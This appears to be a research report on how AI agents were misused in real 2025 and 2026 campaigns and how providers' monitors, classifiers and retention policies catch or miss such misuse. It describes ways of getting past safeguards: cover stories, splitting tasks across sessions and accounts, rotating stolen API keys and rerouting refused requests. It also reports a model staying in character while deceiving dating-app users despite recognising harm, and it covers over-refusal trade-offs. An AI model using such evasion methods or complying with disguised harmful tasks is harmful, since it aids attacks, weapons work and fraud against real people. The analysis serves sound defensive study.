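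It is hard to tell how much dividing the attacks into tasks mattered. In another published example, Claude created a hidden account for later access and ranked stolen data by its intelligence value. A monitor that saw both steps would have had good reason to doubt the cover story, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether they happened in the same context. It is also unclear who planned the attacks, because Anthropic says that Claude divided them into tasks but also that the group's software kept track of the whole operation. If one instance of Claude had the full plan in its context, the cover story probably did more than the division to prevent a refusal.

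Anthropic doesn't describe any step that Claude refused or that a classifier blocked. Most of the attempted break-ins failed, but Anthropic doesn't attribute this to its safeguards, whose main recorded contribution was to flag the activity.

### From one alert to many accounts

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, explained the detection to Congress in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Anthropic had several automated detectors, including classifiers for cyberattacks and rules that match known patterns. One of them raised an alert, and staff investigated immediately.

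*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* attributes the discovery to evidence combined from separate sessions. That describes the investigation better than it describes the first alert. Graham testified that the group had used many accounts, divided the attacks among separate instances of Claude, and hidden where its traffic came from. In the ten days after the first alert, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them.

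The alert came within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm, and the investigation took ten days, so up to about 24 days passed from the first confirmed attack to the end of the investigation. That is slow when an agent can break into a system within hours. When a member of Congress asked why detection had taken so long, Graham cited the hidden traffic, the harmless-looking tasks and the cover story.

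### How much the agent did by itself

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. Outside experts suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's autonomy, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Some thought Anthropic's announcement was marketing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* and *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* also describe scepticism among security researchers.

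A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

The 80% to 90% estimate is hard to interpret. The full report applies it to "tactical" work, while Anthropic's shorter post of the same title applies it to the whole campaign. Anthropic based the estimate on the volume and pattern of requests. It can see only what people do with Claude, so it would have missed any work the group did elsewhere, such as building its software or using the stolen access later. The estimate probably overstates Claude's share of the whole operation. Graham's preliminary estimate that one person using Claude did the work of a ten-person team has the same weakness.

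The exact share matters less for judging the safeguards, because a command that scans a victim's network poses the same problem for a monitor whether a person or an agent chose it. A more serious limitation is that Anthropic's report included no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that outsiders could use to check its account. Anthropic shared the indicators privately with partners.

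### Four cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report came out on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic selected the cases because they were notable or new, so they aren't typical of misuse.

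A group based in northern Yemen used Claude Code to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several instances at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It hid what the software was for and divided the work among sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic discovered the group during an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. Anthropic doesn't state how long the group had been active.

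The same report gives a refusal rate from a real case, which is rare. An Iranian user was building malware and phishing pages to target people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user later split the work into smaller sessions. This agrees with the experiments on divided tasks, although Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the divided requests.

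In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used agents to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The agents looked for weaknesses and reviewed code, and the activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. The activist switched between keys, which mixed the malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic. A monitor that tracked each account separately would have split the evidence across the accounts of several innocent customers. Anthropic doesn't explain how it detected the campaign.

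A Chinese app studio used Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. According to Anthropic, the deception could not be seen from within any single exchange. In a few sampled cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness, but stayed in character. Anthropic doesn't report what first exposed the studio or how long that took.

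The fourth case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Such research can also support vaccine development, and Anthropic doesn't allege that the scientists intended harm. But the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It traced the request to a platform serving dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

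The platform's developers had built it to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts that month, but the operator regained access within days. The operator then got Claude to write much of the code for sending biology requests to more permissive models, by presenting the job as a way to reduce needless refusals.

### Where the harmful purpose was visible

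The table compares what a monitor could probably have seen in each case. Some entries are inferences, because Anthropic doesn't publish the full records.

| Case | In a single message | In a whole run or session | What wider evidence added | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Often hidden by the cover story and small tasks | Probably visible in some runs, such as those involving data theft | Links between accounts and targets | Within two weeks of the first confirmed attack |
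| Yemeni weapons group | Visible in some requests, which the safeguards blocked | Only part of the purpose | The range of weapons under development | Not published |
| French-speaking activist | Unclear | Probably visible when agents attacked live systems | The link between activity on different stolen keys | Not published; the campaign lasted a month |
| Dating apps | Almost never | Almost never | The false advertising and the scale of the deception | Not published |
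| Virus research | Concerning enough to block, but the intent was unclear | Unclear | The military link and the platform's other users | Request blocked immediately; the platform's earlier activity is unclear |

Different monitors would have helped in different cases. A classifier that read only a single exchange was enough to start the investigation into the virus research. A monitor that followed whole runs might have recognised the activist's attacks without linking any accounts. The Yemeni group's case is closer to the experiments on divided tasks, because connecting the group's sessions would have revealed much more of its purpose.

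The dating apps pose a harder problem. A monitor that grouped similar transcripts could easily have found thousands of personas following the same instructions, but a legitimate companion app would produce similar groups. The important difference was that the studio told its customers they were talking to people, which a monitor could discover only with information from outside Claude, such as the apps' advertising.

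### What evidence from caught cases can establish

These cases show that people use cover stories and split up tasks to get harmful work past safeguards on real products. Experiments can show only that such methods work. The cases don't show how often people use them, because nobody knows how much misuse went undetected.

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Because this figure counts only detected accounts, it could rise through either more misuse or better detection. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists outside partners and public sources as ways the company finds misuse. For example, an outside investigative group alerted the company to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic.

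Detection also affects which kinds of misuse appear in the records. Suppose half of all harmful campaigns are visible within one run and the other half only across accounts. If a developer catches 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the share of recorded cases that were visible only across accounts is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.10} \approx 14\%$$

Recorded cases alone make distributed misuse look much rarer than it was. Anthropic's choice of notable cases may introduce the opposite bias, because a sophisticated campaign is more likely to get a detailed write-up than a crude one.

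Anthropic is also reporting on itself, and it benefits if readers think its safeguards work and perhaps if they think its models are powerful. Its admissions of failure are therefore more convincing than its claims of success. It admits, for instance, that Claude refused a request in one set of Chinese surveillance cases but complied after further prompting, and that in another operation Claude complied across many sessions without intervention. The 2026 report also includes internet addresses and other technical indicators for several operations, which gives outsiders more to check than they had in November 2025.

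Anthropic doesn't publish how many harmful requests each group made, how many its safeguards blocked, or how many innocent users triggered the same detectors. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can calculate a detection rate or a false positive rate. Its estimates of uplift are also uncertain, because the same people could have used another model, as the virus researchers' platform did.

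Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos-class models, in these operations. Stronger safeguards may explain this, and some attackers did switch to models they considered less protected. But the finding covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and the company can't always review past activity. For example, the virus researchers' platform reached Claude partly through services that keep no record of conversations.

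## What developers monitor in deployed agents, and what full monitoring would need

Developers' safety documents for their models show more than threat reports do about what the companies look for and where they look. The experiments and the recorded cases suggest that a system able to catch most misuse of agents would need to do six things:

1. See every channel that harmful content or actions can pass through.
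2. Link the steps of a task to the person behind them.
3. Keep records long enough to compare steps taken weeks apart.
4. Act before the harm happens.
5. Distinguish harmful uses of a skill from legitimate ones.
6. Do all this at a cost that developers and honest users will accept.

OpenAI and Anthropic have built parts of such a system, but some of the requirements conflict. For example, longer records make it easier to link steps but reduce the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong.

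### Seeing every channel

OpenAI was already checking tool calls in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. A fast topical classifier decided whether content concerned biology. If so, a slower reasoning model compared the content with a list of biological threats and decided whether the user could see it. According to OpenAI, the system ran on all of the agent's traffic and scanned user messages, external tool calls and the final output.

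The topical classifier caught 96.0% of biology content in testing. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous cases in a deliberately hard test, and about 35% of its flags there were wrong. If both detection rates held on the same traffic and the misses were independent, the pair would catch about 80% of such cases ($0.960 \times 0.838$). OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases.

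The system screened only for biological threats, so a user who wanted the agent to commit fraud faced refusal training and OpenAI's general abuse monitoring, but not this pair of models. OpenAI also let the command line download only images and certain datasets, and blocked the agent from certain websites associated with illegal activity. OpenAI introduced the command-line limit to protect against prompt injection, but it would also restrict malicious users. Such limits make an agent less useful, but they leave fewer actions to monitor.

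GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has two monitors that are easy to confuse. The misuse monitor looks for users who want help with biological, chemical or cyber harm. It keeps the two-tier design of fast classifiers and a slower model. As in GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the fast classifiers read the activations of the model being monitored. The slower model assigns each flagged response to a type of threat and blocks the response if the risk is high. In higher-risk uses, an activation classifier can also pause a reply partway through while another check is run to determine whether it is harmful.

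The misalignment monitor checks whether an agent acts outside its user's instructions, for example by deleting files the user wanted to keep. It processes the model's reasoning and actions along with the conversation's inputs and outputs.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and screens all of the model's traffic for cyber misuse with a cascade like the one Cunningham and colleagues developed, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

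| Monitor | What it reads | What it looks for | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent's misuse monitor | User messages, external tool calls, final output | Biological threats | Block content |
| GPT-6 Astra's misuse monitor | Messages in the conversation and the model's activations | Biological, chemical and cyber misuse | Pause or block a response |
| GPT-6 Astra's misalignment monitor | Reasoning, actions, inputs and outputs | Actions outside the user's instructions | Pause or end the conversation, alert a business customer |
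| Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers | Activations for all traffic, the conversation for flagged traffic | Cyber misuse | Block a request or pass it to a weaker model |

Astra's misalignment monitor has the fullest record, but it checks for misalignment rather than misuse. If a user asks for a fake online shop and the agent builds one, the agent has stayed within its instructions. A developer could in principle check the same record for misuse. OpenAI has moved in this direction for accounts it considers high-risk, by giving its monitoring systems more context to detect cyber abuse. This suggests that the misuse monitor has less context for most users.

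Visible reasoning is also becoming a less reliable signal, as UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). Monitors that depend on the model's reasoning may therefore lose some of their advantage, and the record of actions becomes more important.

Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers mainly on longer agent tasks because it considers these the route to widespread abuse. This addresses a weakness of earlier probes, which were trained on examples from chats. 10a Labs, a company that tested the classifiers on a ransomware task for about 20 hours, found that they responded both to risky keywords and to the overall pattern of an attack once enough of its pieces appeared together. This is encouraging for detecting attacks split into smaller tasks, provided the pieces are in one conversation.

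Monitoring more channels doesn't help with kinds of harm that a classifier isn't meant to detect. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or another cyber element. The deception in the dating-app case would have been outside their scope, even if they had monitored the whole conversation. Neither company's monitors can track what a program does on a user's own computer unless the result returns to the model.

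### Linking the steps to one user

In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI assumes that a user can split a task into permitted steps and combine them "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", and it assesses the risk of the whole operation instead of a single request. The scenarios include an attack program that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in to the international financial system that causes billions of dollars in damage.

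The published safeguards cover only part of this threat model. The real-time misuse monitor works on conversations, and account enforcement is largely responsible for linking one conversation to another. When an account reaches a certain level of risk, an automated system reviews it more closely, and sometimes a person does too. For cyber misuse, the evidence can include repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale.

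OpenAI can respond to a flag by monitoring the account more closely, making its blocking stricter, inviting the user to apply for special access, or banning the user. It also trained Astra with a stricter setting, used for high-risk accounts, in which the model refuses most dual-use cyber requests. A graded response suits the weak evidence that builds up across sessions, because if only 3% of flags are right, a stricter setting harms wrongly flagged users much less than a ban would.

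Outside cyber misuse, OpenAI also has a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence, where a single message typically doesn't reveal the user's intent. The same approach could help with divided tasks, but the warning signs would be harder to define. For example, a conversation about setting up a server gives little reason for concern, even if the server is later used in an attack.

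Models can also make some of these connections themselves. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked Claude Mythos 5 for the components of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. The model declined the later requests because of what it had already supplied. It could do this only because all the requests were in one conversation.

#### Users behind other companies' products

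A company that builds a product on a model may send thousands of people's requests through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach a safety identifier to each request to show which user sent it. OpenAI can then restrict that user without cutting off the whole product. But the identifier is optional, and without it OpenAI receives all the users' requests mixed together.

OpenAI's Responses API lets developers send stateless requests, which carry no lasting conversation identifier. The misalignment monitor still checks each request and can send an alert, but it can't join requests from the same run into one trajectory or automatically pause the conversation.

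A monitor may receive a long history even when each request is stateless, because the model needs the earlier conversation to continue a task and the user's software usually has to resend much of it each time. But the monitor can't reliably tell whether two requests belong to the same run.

#### What a provider knows about its users

Reliable identity checks would make accounts harder to replace, but a provider may know little about its users. In June 2026, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with immediate effect. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1, after the government lifted the restriction.

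Payment details or devices might reveal that one person is behind several accounts, but checking nationality is a different problem. Any strong check requires people to give up information before they have done anything suspicious. Some honest users, such as a journalist researching a government's hacking tools, would rather not. A check at sign-up also provides little protection if an attacker later takes over the account. OpenAI's threat model includes both stolen accounts and misuse by approved users.

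### Keeping records

To compare sessions, a monitor has to keep some record of the earlier ones. Many business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's outputs after processing them. A law firm or a hospital may need such an agreement before it can use a model.

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of all traffic to its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5. Anthropic said the records would help it detect new jailbreaks, identify attacks spread over many requests, and reduce false positives. It promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. Consumer plans already kept conversations, so the change mainly affected business customers with zero-retention agreements.

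Anthropic dropped the data retention requirement less than three months later, after businesses objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. By then, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a system for monitoring its most capable models without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. Anthropic now pairs zero data retention with a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

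A classifier that checks each request as it arrives can work under these agreements, because it doesn't need data from earlier sessions. Combining evidence across sessions is harder. Even the 30-day rule might have been too short for that, because OpenAI assumed in its threat model for ChatGPT agent that someone developing a biological weapon would need the model's help over weeks or months.

Suppose an attacker spreads twenty steps evenly over 90 days, and each step is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. A 30-day record contains about seven of those steps. If the steps are independent, the evidence multiplies to

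$$2^7 = 128 \quad \text{instead of} \quad 2^{20} \approx 1{,}050{,}000$$

If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, someone who has taken those seven steps has about a 0.13% chance of being one. If all twenty steps were recorded, the chance would be 91%.

A provider could keep a risk score, or a list of the components a user has obtained, and delete the text of the conversations. Magnet, the detector that counts such components, could work largely this way. This would reveal less about each user, though a note that someone has collected three of the five parts of an attack is still sensitive. The note would also be hard to correct, because a reviewer couldn't read the original conversations to check it. OpenAI faces a similar difficulty with Astra's misalignment monitor, because its privacy commitments mean it can't always explain in detail why it paused a conversation.

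Zero retention also covers less for an agent than customers might expect. Anthropic warns that it may not apply to data that outside websites process during a web search. An agent researching a confidential merger could leave data with a dozen other companies, even if Anthropic keeps none.

### Acting in time

Astra's misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent, which doesn't wait for the monitor's result before taking its next action. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. The alternative is to hold each action until the check finishes, as the activation classifiers do when they pause a reply.

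The trade-off is easy to estimate. Suppose a check takes $d$ seconds and a run has $N$ tool calls. Holding every call adds

$$N \times d$$

seconds to the run. If the agent doesn't wait, and $n$ subagents each act every $s$ seconds, the number of further actions they take before the monitor can stop them is about

$$\frac{n \times d}{s}$$

If each check takes ten seconds, holding every call until its check finishes would add 50 minutes to a run of 300 calls. If calls aren't held, a single agent that acts every five seconds would take two more actions before the check finishes. That may be acceptable if the actions are easy to reverse. But OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents when testing its ability to find vulnerabilities, and that many subagents acting at the same rate would take about 128 more actions.

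A cascade reduces the delay because only suspicious content waits for the slow check. A developer could also hold only the actions that are hard to undo, such as sending data to another computer, and let the agent keep reading files. This works only if the monitor can recognise those actions, and a command that starts a program may not reveal what the program will do.

Some harmful tasks become recognisable only after the agent has begun. Anthropic ran Fable 5's cyber classifiers on ExploitBench, in which a model must write exploits for 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. That is early in a run that could last 300 turns, and much of the work before the flag may have been reading code. But an attack on a poorly protected live system might need fewer than 27 turns.

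#### Handing the request to a weaker model

In Anthropic's apps, when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the app tells the user about the switch. The developer interface blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have a weaker model answer instead.

Switching to Opus 4.8 disrupts an honest user who triggers the classifier by mistake much less than a refusal would, but an attacker may still get some help. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no more uplift on cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers triggered consistently in its cyber tests and Opus 4.8 handled the tasks instead. The protection therefore depends on how safe Opus 4.8 is.

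In another Anthropic test, an automated attacker, a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusals, tried to get a target model to complete short cyberattack tasks. It had up to 400 turns, could go back or start again after a block, and could split a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, and 5% with Fable 5.

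The drop from 57% to 5% is strong evidence that better classifiers can make divided tasks much harder to complete. But the 5% presumably comes from a setup that blocked flagged requests outright. If Opus 4.8 had answered them, the attacker would probably have completed far more tasks. For someone using Anthropic's apps, 57% may be closer to the risk on simple tasks like these, some of which involved little more than encrypting files on a remote server.

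There are two other reasons for caution. Anthropic trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated attackers, so they may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker. The classifiers also block a lot of harmless cyber work, so they may have blocked the pieces of a task without detecting their purpose.

Outside testers found weaknesses in the safeguards but had trouble exploiting them for long tasks. UK AISI needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable 5 to take several malicious steps with tools, but not to complete long tasks reliably. Trajectory Labs used Opus 4.8, with safeguards much like Fable 5's, to exploit a Firefox vulnerability. It had developed its method on an earlier version of the safeguards and took five days to adapt it to the launch version. These results fit OpenAI's argument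 that long agent runs are harder to jailbreak than single questions.

### Judging dual use

Fable 5's cyber classifiers sort requests into four categories, which differ in how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading security software, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
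| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic writes that work in the high-risk category is legitimate or harmful depending on context, meaning who is doing it and with what authorisation. A monitor with a complete record of the run, including every tool call, could detect an agent breaking into a server, but it couldn't determine whether the server's owner had hired the user to test it.

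The user can claim to have permission, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did. Newer models aren't necessarily better at resisting such claims. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

#### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra blocks a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

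That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic's earlier system refused on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many queries. If every query had an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, a 20-query session would have about a 1% chance of at least one. Fable 5's rate could be as much as five times that. Its classifiers also cover far more subjects, including most of biology and chemistry at launch.

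The margin affected some ordinary requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" got an answer from the weaker model, although the same question soon got a normal response. In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this cut biology blocks by about 85%, while virology and toxicology remained off limits. A reduction that large suggests much of the original margin had covered work Anthropic was willing to allow.

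The cyber classifiers became stricter after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

OpenAI's biology safeguards show a similar trade-off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra on requests it thought a model should refuse and on others it considered harmless. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests in the first group, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%. But Astra also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

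#### Trusted access

Trusted-access programmes give approved users more help than the public gets. They replace some of the guesswork about a request with information about the person making it. OpenAI planned such a programme for biology when it released ChatGPT agent. Approved customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but the safeguards would still block help with weapons.

OpenAI's current programme for security professionals includes an access level called Daybreak Blue, under which Astra completes far more security requests than under standard access. For working demonstrations of an exploit, which defenders use to find out which vulnerabilities are serious enough to fix first, completion rises from 2.4% to 92%. For authorised attacks that test a company's defences, it rises from 7.4% to 76.9%. Some limits remain under Daybreak Blue, and Astra fully completed only 3.5%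 of a separate set of advanced cyber requests that went beyond the level's intended scope.

These figures also show how much help defenders lose without approval. OpenAI lets individuals apply as well as organisations, but it is expanding access in phases. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may need this help as much as a large security company does, but may have less to show a reviewer and less time to apply.

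Anthropic separates its versions more sharply. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offers it only to approved partners. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the November models, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 still has strong cyber and biology safeguards, and organisations can apply for Mythos through expanded verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

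An approved account is more valuable to steal, and an approved user may later act outside the agreed purpose. OpenAI therefore keeps monitoring approved users and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue. Trusted access is only a partial answer. It lets a developer block more of the public's dual-use requests with less disruption to approved professionals, but it doesn't help the developer judge requests from everyone else.

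### Bearing the cost

Anthropic estimated that a misuse cascade would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. Reading an agent's full record appears to take much more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes the misalignment monitor, which covers all tool-using work outside the company, as having a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. A misuse monitor that read as much would presumably need a similar amount of computation, unless both checks could share one reading of the record.

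The cost of human review is harder to reduce. Someone has to read the cases that automated systems can't settle, and reviewing a long agent run may mean understanding hundreds of tool calls. The reviewer may also need expertise in biology or computer security. If a developer saves money by acting on automated flags alone, it will mistakenly block or ban more honest users.

How much protection monitoring adds depends on what an attacker could do with an unmonitored model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no provider reads the requests, links the sessions or bans the account. They can also remove the model's refusals. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others could monitor its use, but an attacker can switch to a host that doesn't or run the model themselves.

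Anthropic's investigation of the Amazon bypass showed that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. The bypass therefore gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere, but fixing it made Fable 5 less convenient for ordinary programmers.

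Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block the search for vulnerabilities only when other widely available models couldn't find them. As open-weight models improve, more of this work should move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, even if Fable 5 doesn't change. A developer that kept blocking the reclassified work would inconvenience defenders and do little to stop attackers.

Monitoring is still useful while guarded models remain more capable than unguarded ones, because an attacker who needs the strongest model has to use a service that can detect the attempt. But users can combine models, as the virus researchers' platform did, and even perfect monitoring of one service would then record only the steps they chose to take there.
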